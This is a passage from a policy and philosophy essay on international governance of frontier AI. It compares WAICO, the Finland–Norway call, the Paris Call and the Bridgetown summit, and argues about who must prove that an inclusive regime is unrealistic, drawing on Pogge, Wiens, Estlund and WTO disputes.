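| Bletchley summit on AI safety, 2023 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OECD principles on AI | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | 5 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | 0.25 | 3 |

WAICO has the highest possible score for breadth, and shares the lowest score for organisation and the highest for orientation towards sovereignty and development. The EU AI Act is at the other end of the orientation scale. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing international organisation admits every state without a test of political values and also centres its agenda on development. They expect WAICO to work mainly as a place where developing countries agree on a common position before larger negotiations, and less as a source of rival rules.

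The July agreement has probably made the organisation score out of date. WAICO now has a charter and a list of founders, which should bring the score to at least 2 once the charter is public. The breadth score needs more care because it measures who may join, while the list of 29 founders, 15% of the UN's members, shows only who has joined. In June nobody had specified who would pay for WAICO or how it would make decisions. Until it has voting rules, it is impossible to tell whether members other than China will have a real say, so WAICO is an open organisation but not clearly an inclusive regime.

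Broader bodies tend to be less organised, but the relationship is loose. Every entry with 4 or 5 points for organisation has a breadth of 0.50 or less, yet the correlation between breadth and organisation across all fifteen entries is only about −0.35, where −1 would mean that one falls in step as the other rises and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Without WAICO and the 2023 Chinese declaration on which it builds, the correlation is almost 0.

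How formally a body is organised is also separate from what it requires of its members. UNESCO's recommendation scores 3, yet governments can ignore it, while a body with a small office could in principle enforce strict rules. The team assigned the scores by judgement and did not test whether other readers would give the same ones. Their study is useful for seeing who may join what, but it can't establish how much states would accept.

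### From the Finland–Norway call to Bridgetown

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which comes closer to proposing a licensing agency. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

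Reports differ on how many countries signed the call. The published list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, so the call began with 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The call was still open for endorsement, so another country may have joined by then.

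Alongside Western countries, the list includes Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had joined WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, two months earlier, and its government evidently saw no conflict between that organisation and an international body that verifies what developers do.

The signatories promised only to support an idea, and the phrase "explore creating" is cautious. Their proposed institution could set standards and call meetings, but they did not ask for it to have the power to refuse licences or stop training runs. It would have much less power than the agencies described by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues, though those agencies would also need agreed standards and verification before they could enforce anything.

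France had not signed the September call by 22 September, but it took up the subject seven weeks later with the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The other five had already signed the September call, so the Paris Call at first added only France to the coalition. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government as supporters.

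Unlike the September statement, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories. The first ten included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would let a government without its own testing institute compare models from different companies.

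Signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the commitment is only as strong as national rules. It adds little for a developer whose government has few rules, and a government could keep its standards low to help its own companies. Trager and colleagues wanted certification to solve this last problem.

Macron has suggested a way to give the commitments more force. In a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reports. If the signatories did this, they would come close to the import bans in the IAIO proposal. Their citizens and businesses could lose access to some of the best models, so it would also be the first step most of them had taken that required a sacrifice.

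The UN and Barbados hosted that summit in Bridgetown. Its closing statement asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country access to a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

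Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, showed what a small state might want from frontier developers besides money. When asked, she agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. As a condition of buying a company's models, she also wanted a switch that would let her government cut off access to them in an emergency. A developer could agree to both terms without giving Barbados any say over training. The terms would protect the country against some accidents, but not against a dangerous model used elsewhere.

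Guterres used the summit to propose a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. Reports differ on how much he asked of governments. The UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica, quotes a call for states to "begin discussions", whereas Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. Governments could satisfy the call for discussions with a single meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to develop the framework itself.

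Britain may provide another route to a global AI agreement. It had not signed the Finland–Norway call by 22 September, but Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker such an agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement there would need their support from the start. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway announced on 12 November that they would cooperate more closely on AI, including on international governance.

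### American and Chinese policy

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Domestically, it also leaves much to developers. President Trump brought several technology executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). If an international agency worked through national regulators, there would be little American regulation for it to certify.

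China's own documents are more supportive of international organisations. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan when it proposed WAICO. In Guey and colleagues' translation, the plan's six principles call for AI that benefits people, supports development and stays safe and controllable, and for cooperation that is open, fair, inclusive and respectful of sovereignty. Chinese statements also present the UN as the main place to make global rules.

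This policy would be compatible with an organisation open to every state. It is less clear that China would let such an organisation restrict Chinese developers. China could cite respect for sovereignty to refuse foreign inspectors, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, although a design like the IAIO would reduce this problem. China did not join the September call, which mentioned verification.

The United States and China have been more willing to deal with each other. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next meeting would take place by November. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026,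 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's one-page statement also gave few details, and describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives US treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account of what they added. He first said that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, but then referred only to "major" military actions, which could leave smaller attacks to machines. Neither version restricts the training or release of frontier models.

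Competition continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no contradiction, because a promise about military decisions, unlike an agreement to slow training, does not require either country to give up its position in the race.

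### Low demands or two reluctant governments

One explanation for this record is that states join broad AI bodies only when membership requires little of them. No arrangement open to all states is known to have imposed a limit on its members' developers, and the Paris Call, which tripled its number of governments in two weeks, binds none of them. The resistance of Brazil, Argentina and South Africa in the nuclear fuel dispute suggests that reluctance to accept limits extends beyond the leading powers.

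The rival explanation is that most governments would now accept more, and that Washington and Beijing are the obstacle. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Speeches commit governments to little, but the September call went further by naming an institution and giving it a role in verification. Its signatories include the Netherlands, whose chip-making machines give it more influence than most countries without a leading AI company.

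One weakness of that evidence is that most of the signatories have no frontier developer, so the rules they want would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. A government's wish to have other countries' companies inspected is little guide to what it would accept for itself. The phrase "two governments" is also too simple, because Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign in September either. France's later initiative shows that a government that doesn't sign isn't necessarily opposed.

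It is hard to decide between the explanations because nobody has yet offered states a demanding agreement that all of them could join. Several coming decisions could help:

| Decision | Evidence that states accept only low demands | Evidence that two governments are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to make market access depend on the Paris Call | Its signatories keep buying models from developers that refuse its principles | Its signatories turn such models away and accept the cost |
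| What to put in the UN framework | Many governments remove verification from the draft | Most governments support verification, but the United States or China blocks it |
| Which duties WAICO's members accept | Founders resist payments or rules that affect their own companies | Founders accept both |
| How to respond if the United States and China agree on limits | Other states still refuse to limit themselves | Other states quickly accept the same limits |

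The UN negotiations would show most clearly what governments are willing to join if governments recorded their positions before the United States and China announced theirs. Otherwise a government that disliked verification could cite an expected American or Chinese refusal instead of stating its own objection, and one that supported verification might not argue for it.

The low demands on governments explain their actions so far, and the evidence that they are becoming more willing comes mostly from their statements. Those statements show more support for a licensing agency than for a global laboratory that would replace national and company projects. Twenty governments have asked for common standards and verification, which are the beginnings of a licensing agency, while none of these bodies or statements proposes a global laboratory. The nearest equivalents are Bridgetown's regional chip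 pools and the European Future AI Initiative, and both would let the leading developers continue.

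## Who has to prove that an inclusive regime is unrealistic

There is so little evidence of what states would accept that the outcome of the argument can depend on who has the burden of proof. Defenders of a club can't prove today that an inclusive regime is unrealistic, so the club remains unjustified if the burden is theirs. If supporters of inclusion have to prove that their regime is realistic, the club looks like the best option left, because they don't have the evidence either.

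### The burden on the club's defenders

A club would stop other states from doing something they are now free to do, and people who restrict others normally owe them a reason. The philosopher Pogge makes a similar argument in *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*. If we discovered very poor people on Venus and ignored them, we would be failing to help them, but we would have done nothing to keep them poor. On Earth, however, rich countries control the rules of the world economy, so they share responsibility for the severe poverty that those rules foreseeably produce, if a feasible alternative would avoid it. Wiens (2012) notes in *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis* that Pogge expects defenders of the existing order to prove that no such alternative exists.

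A country that merely builds better AI than its neighbours is closer to the Venus case. A club that bans training elsewhere and cuts off trade is imposing rules, so its founders must justify them to the excluded states. But inclusive regimes would restrict people too. A licensing agency would turn some developers away, and MAGIC would shut down every other frontier project. The club differs because its members keep for themselves what they forbid to others, so they have to justify the inequality as well as the restriction.

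Nobody could prove that every conceivable inclusive regime would fail. It is fairer to ask the club's defenders to name the obstacle to each of the best published designs and give evidence that the obstacle is real. A good argument against MAGIC alone would not be enough, because it would not rule out the IAIO.

The founders would also know more than anyone outside, including what they had offered China and how it replied, and they could see companies' unpublished security reviews. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders in this position to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car. Likewise, an institution that persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it should be presumed illegitimate. Outsiders can easily tell whether an institution's officials answer their questions, even though they can seldom measure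 whether it does better than its alternatives.

Some secrecy is justified, because a club could not publish its training methods or intelligence sources. Buchanan and Keohane also accept that open negotiations can encourage governments to take aggressive positions for show, which makes a breakdown more likely. They therefore treat the presumption of openness as very strong but rebuttable. The club's founders could still let independent experts with security clearance examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. They could also release the offers and replies once talks had ended.

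This argument is limited because the founders cannot disclose what they don't know. Chinese leaders are better placed than American ones to say whether China would accept inspections. Whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it, and that will often but not always be the club.

The club's members would also benefit if everyone concluded that nothing fairer was possible, because they could then keep their votes and profits with a clear conscience. Pogge thinks a similar interest distorts research on poverty, because affluent people do not want to see themselves as connected to it and so are biased against data and researchers that suggest they are. People also tend to overlook causes that seem constant, such as the oxygen in the air when they explain a fire. Analysts could overlook American unwillingness to share control of AI in the same way, and would then look for the obstacles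 to an inclusive regime only in Beijing or at the United Nations.

A party with a stake in the answer may still be right. Supporters of inclusion have a stake too, since small states would gain votes and international officials would gain a larger role. This is a reason to want evidence from both sides that others can check. For example, both sides could record their predictions before a negotiation and compare them with what happened.

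### The burden on supporters of inclusion

Nobody has ever run a universal licensing agency for AI or a global AI laboratory, and no group of nine governments has ever jointly run a monopoly on frontier AI. People who want to entrust the world's safety to a new institution should explain why it would work. Only development by companies and individual states under national rules has a track record. Novelty is therefore a reason to prefer the status quo to both proposals, but it is no reason to prefer the club to an inclusive regime.

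Supporters of either proposal could reduce the uncertainty by testing parts of their proposal. For instance, regulators from several countries could inspect a data centre together, or delegates could vote on whether to release a model in a simulated emergency. Such trials would be cheap, but they would reveal little about how governments behave when the consequences are real.

A stronger argument is that a failed attempt could be catastrophic. Estlund (2014) argues in *Utopophobia* that a standard of justice can be correct even if nobody will ever meet it, but concedes that trying to meet such a standard and failing can be disastrous. Some measures are good only as a package. A surgeon, for example, should not make an incision if she is not going to sew it up. Governments would make the same mistake if they opened their research to every member state before any safeguards worked, or stopped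 their own training while a rival carried on.

The argument applies much more to steps that governments cannot reverse than to talks that leave existing safeguards in place. It also applies to the club, because a ban that left China out could provoke a faster race or a war. Supporters of each arrangement should therefore explain, for every major step, what would happen if the next step never came. The strength of evidence they need, like the probability threshold, depends on the stakes.

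### Wiens's Feasible Alternatives Principle

Wiens places the burden on reformers but is willing to keep it "reasonably light". He cares more about what their evidence is about. Under the Feasible Alternatives Principle, justice requires an agent to carry out a reform only if

- the reform is feasible, assuming that the agent is motivated to carry it out and willingly bears the costs that morality requires, and
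- the reform improves on the status quo from the standpoint of justice.

Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not prove that justice requires the reform.

The assumption about motivation is similar to Lawford-Smith's. An agent's own unwillingness does not make a reform infeasible, but other people's resistance can. If the agent could foreseeably win those people over, it may have a duty to do that first.

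The principle compares a reform with the status quo. No club exists yet, so anyone who says justice requires the United States and its allies to found one is also proposing a reform and has to meet the same two conditions.

Wiens argues that to show a reform is feasible, its supporters must explain what keeps the present situation in place, what would have to happen for the reform to begin, and how those two processes would affect each other. Pointing to a general pattern is not enough. Bad weather reduces attendance at outdoor sports, but to explain why, we need to know whether rain puts people off or blocks the roads. "Great powers resist inspection" is also only a pattern. If governments fear espionage, the regime could limit what inspectors see. If companies are lobbying against inspection, governments could compensate them. Neither remedy will help if a government simply wants to win.

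Wiens tests this on Pogge's own proposal for reducing poverty, a small charge on natural resources called the Global Resources Dividend. A charge of $3 on each barrel of oil would raise about $90 billion a year, or 0.14% of the world's output, and add about seven cents to a gallon of petrol. Wiens accepts that the world could afford this but argues that Pogge has not shown it to be feasible. Similar ideas, such as taxes on currency trading and carbon, have met strong resistance for years, and Pogge does not explain how the dividend would overcome it. The case for a shared laboratory has the same gap if its supporters show only that governments could pay for it.

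Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, Wiens adds that states have to agree on terms and then enforce them. Solving one problem can make the other worse, because a state that expects an agreement to last has more reason to hold out for better terms. Good verification could therefore make an AI agreement easier to enforce but harder to negotiate, since a government that accepted too few votes in an agency would be held to that deal. Even if supporters of the agency prove that inspectors can catch hidden training, they still have to explain why governments would sign.

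Even a feasible reform may address the wrong cause. The philosopher Simon Caney recommends stronger global institutions partly because they could solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Wiens replies that much injustice persists because states want incompatible things. The AI race could be either kind of problem. If the American and Chinese governments would both prefer to slow down but fear being overtaken, verification addresses the cause. If each mainly wants to lead, verification would confirm that the other was complying with an agreement, but it wouldn't make either want one. The US treasury secretary's argument that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models could fit either explanation.

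### When a refusal is an excuse

Suppose an American official says that a shared laboratory open to every state is unrealistic because the United States would refuse to join. Under Wiens's principle, that refusal does not show that the laboratory is unrealistic, because the United States is the agent whose duty is in question.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, describes Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Only selfishness keeps Bill from bringing himself to stop, and it would be silly to conclude that he therefore has no duty to stop. Estlund accepts that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but he counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By that standard, a government with the money, chips and staff to join a laboratory is able to join, however unlikely it is to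 do so.

The official may have a better reason in mind. For example, joining might expose the country to attack, and so involve a greater sacrifice than it can be morally required to make. That would be a real defence, but it is a claim about danger that other people can examine, and the official hides it by calling the laboratory unrealistic.

It also matters who is speaking. An American president might want to join but be unable to persuade two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. The president could then truthfully say that someone else stands in the way, but the United States as a whole could not, because the Senate is part of its government.

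The official might instead say that China would refuse. This may be a good reason, since the United States cannot decide for China. But the official needs evidence that China would refuse this particular design even if the United States offered fair terms.

China's refusal might also depend on America's. If each government refuses only because it expects the other to, each can cite the other as an obstacle, although nothing else blocks the joint laboratory. Estlund's discussion of groups suggests how to resolve this. One singer cannot sing a three-note chord and so has no duty to, but each member of a choir can often sing their own note. Similarly, the United States cannot create a joint laboratory with China by itself, but it can promise to join if China does. If China still refused, the United States would have a much stronger excuse for not taking part.

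| Speaker | American refusal | Chinese refusal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own choice, so no excuse | An obstacle, if it would survive a fair American offer |
| China | An obstacle, if it would survive a fair Chinese offer | Its own choice, so no excuse |
| Any other state | An obstacle that Washington could remove | An obstacle that Beijing could remove |

### What a third country may say

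Brazil, for example, controls neither decision and has to plan around both. It may say that it cannot create a global laboratory that includes the two leading powers, and that it has no duty to do so, without saying that the laboratory is impossible for them. Estlund illustrates this distinction with his own case. He could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he never will, and nobody could persuade him to at a price they could afford. He writes, "My dancing is easy—your getting me to dance is impossible." Similarly, Brazil can say that the United States and China could join but won't.

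Brazil might then join an American club because staying out would be worse, but this would not show that the club was justified. Estlund discusses a professor who has a duty to review a manuscript but knows that he would put it off. It may be best for him to decline so that the editor can ask somebody else, but he still ought to accept the review and do it. A duty still holds even when someone's failure to meet it makes another choice best. Brazil could therefore sign the club's treaty while stating its objection.

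MacAskill's case for a coalition of democracies has the same structure, because it takes as given that the United States is unwilling to accept less influence. An independent philosopher or an allied government can reasonably argue this way. The American government cannot use the argument to defend its own privileges, because it would be citing its own refusal to accept less influence.

The distinction also affects how to read Buchanan and Keohane's condition of comparative benefit, because they do not say for whom a better alternative has to be feasible. If the members' own refusal counted, a club could make every alternative infeasible by rejecting it, and so protect its own right to rule. The condition can constrain a club only if critics may disregard that refusal. On that reading, a club could lack legitimacy even though Brazil was wise to join it.

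These arguments don't justify starting to build a laboratory that the leading powers will boycott. Estlund himself calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave. Brazil can use his distinction to work out whom to blame, but it still has to decide what to do.

Some philosophers would also excuse the unwilling more readily. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, argues that a lack of motivation can limit a person's duties once they have made a good-faith effort to overcome it. Estlund holds that being unable to bring yourself to do something does not remove the duty to do it. He defended this position in *Reply to Wiens* (2015) and, after Wiens answered in *Rejoinder to Estlund* (2016), maintained it again in 2020. The disagreement matters less for AI than it seems, because a government that had never tried to persuade its own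 legislature and public would have no excuse on either view.

### Ways to divide the burden

Each side has to prove its own causal claims. This follows from Wiens's demand for explanations, and it means that neither side has to prove everything.

| Claim | Who has to support it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China would refuse equal terms | Defenders of the club | A record of the terms offered and the reply |
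| A small membership would prevent leaks | Defenders of the club | An independent security review of both designs |
| The club would share power later | Defenders of the club | Binding voting rules in its first treaty |
| States would admit inspectors | Supporters of inclusion | Trial inspections in several countries |
| Inspectors would find hidden training | Supporters of inclusion | Tests on large clusters whose operators try to cheat |
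| Failed talks would leave no gap in protection | Supporters of inclusion | Treaty terms that keep existing safeguards in force |

The main objection is that the two sides have very unequal means. In a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute, for example, the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on internet gambling and invited the United States to help find a less restrictive rule. The United States declined. A WTO panel counted this refusal against the United States, but the WTO's Appellate Body overturned that finding in 2005, according to the advocacy network Our World Is Not for Sale. The Appellate Body also faulted Antigua for not proposing a reasonably available alternative. Our World Is Not for Sale concluded that a member with more resources might have won.

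A small state would be at an even greater disadvantage on frontier AI, because a few companies and governments hold most of the evidence. The club's founders could pay for independent research, or the UN's scientific panel could assess both sides' claims. But dividing the burden this way still doesn't settle the question when neither side can prove its case, which is likely to be common.

**The club's founders show that they made a serious offer.** Under this rule, they would have to show that they had tried to create an inclusive regime, but not that one was impossible. Another WTO dispute provides a model, in which the United States had banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not adequately protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the American programme because it required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same policies as the United States. According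 to Quimbee's case summary, *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, the Appellate Body also said that the United States had to negotiate in good faith with all the countries concerned.

The United States then negotiated with Southeast Asian countries, among others. When Malaysia challenged the ban again, the Appellate Body ruled for the United States in October 2001. IATP, an American agriculture and trade institute, reports that the ban could stay as long as the United States kept making "ongoing serious good faith efforts" to reach a multilateral agreement, even if those efforts failed. The founders of an AI club could likewise offer an inclusive regime first, and form the club only if other states rejected it.

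Lawyers disagree about when a duty to negotiate arises. *The “Necessary” Connection Between the Duty to Negotiate and Least Restrictive Measures* argues that the shrimp ruling made the duty depend on trade discrimination and an available less restrictive measure, and that the gambling ruling separated the duty from these conditions. An AI club would treat states unequally, and the licensing agency is a possible less restrictive alternative, so the duty would be easier to defend there than in most trade disputes.

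Governments can make an offer hoping that others will refuse it. Historians still dispute whether the American offer of 1946 was sincere. The WTO had judges to assess the shrimp negotiations, but an AI club would have none. The founders should therefore show their sincerity in ways that are easier to check than their motives, by giving up something of value, answering the other side's stated objections with a revised proposal, and offering terms they would accept if the positions were reversed. A rival could also drag out the talks while it caught up, so the offer would need a deadline.

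**Other states accept the club provisionally, with set dates for review.** Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could periodically reaffirm the treaties that create an institution, so that their consent is ongoing. Other states might approve a club for two years, for example, and then decide whether to renew it. This would let them accept some unfairness in an emergency without accepting it permanently. By Fearon's reasoning, temporary terms might also be easier to negotiate, because a government that got a bad deal could soon renegotiate. By the same reasoning, though, members might take less care to keep a promise they expected to expire.

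However, a review is useful only if an unfavourable result can still force the club to change. By the time of the review, its members might control far more powerful AI and need nothing from anyone else. Intelsat's interim terms lasted three years beyond their target date, and Intelsat had much less power over its critics than the club would have. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, even a two-year wait would be too long.

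The treaty could make the review harder to ignore by having the members' privileges lapse automatically unless a majority of non-member states voted to renew them. The limits on dangerous training would remain, so non-members would not have to choose between an unfair club and no protection. Non-members would also need to keep some bargaining power, such as control over chip-making machines or enough computing power to run their own models. Otherwise, the members could ignore the lapse and keep their privileges.

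Governments could combine the three methods by requiring a serious offer before anyone founds a club and accepting the club provisionally if the offer fails. At each review, the members would have to show that the obstacle they cited still exists. If they cited China's refusal and China has since changed its position, they would have to reopen the offer or give up their privileges.
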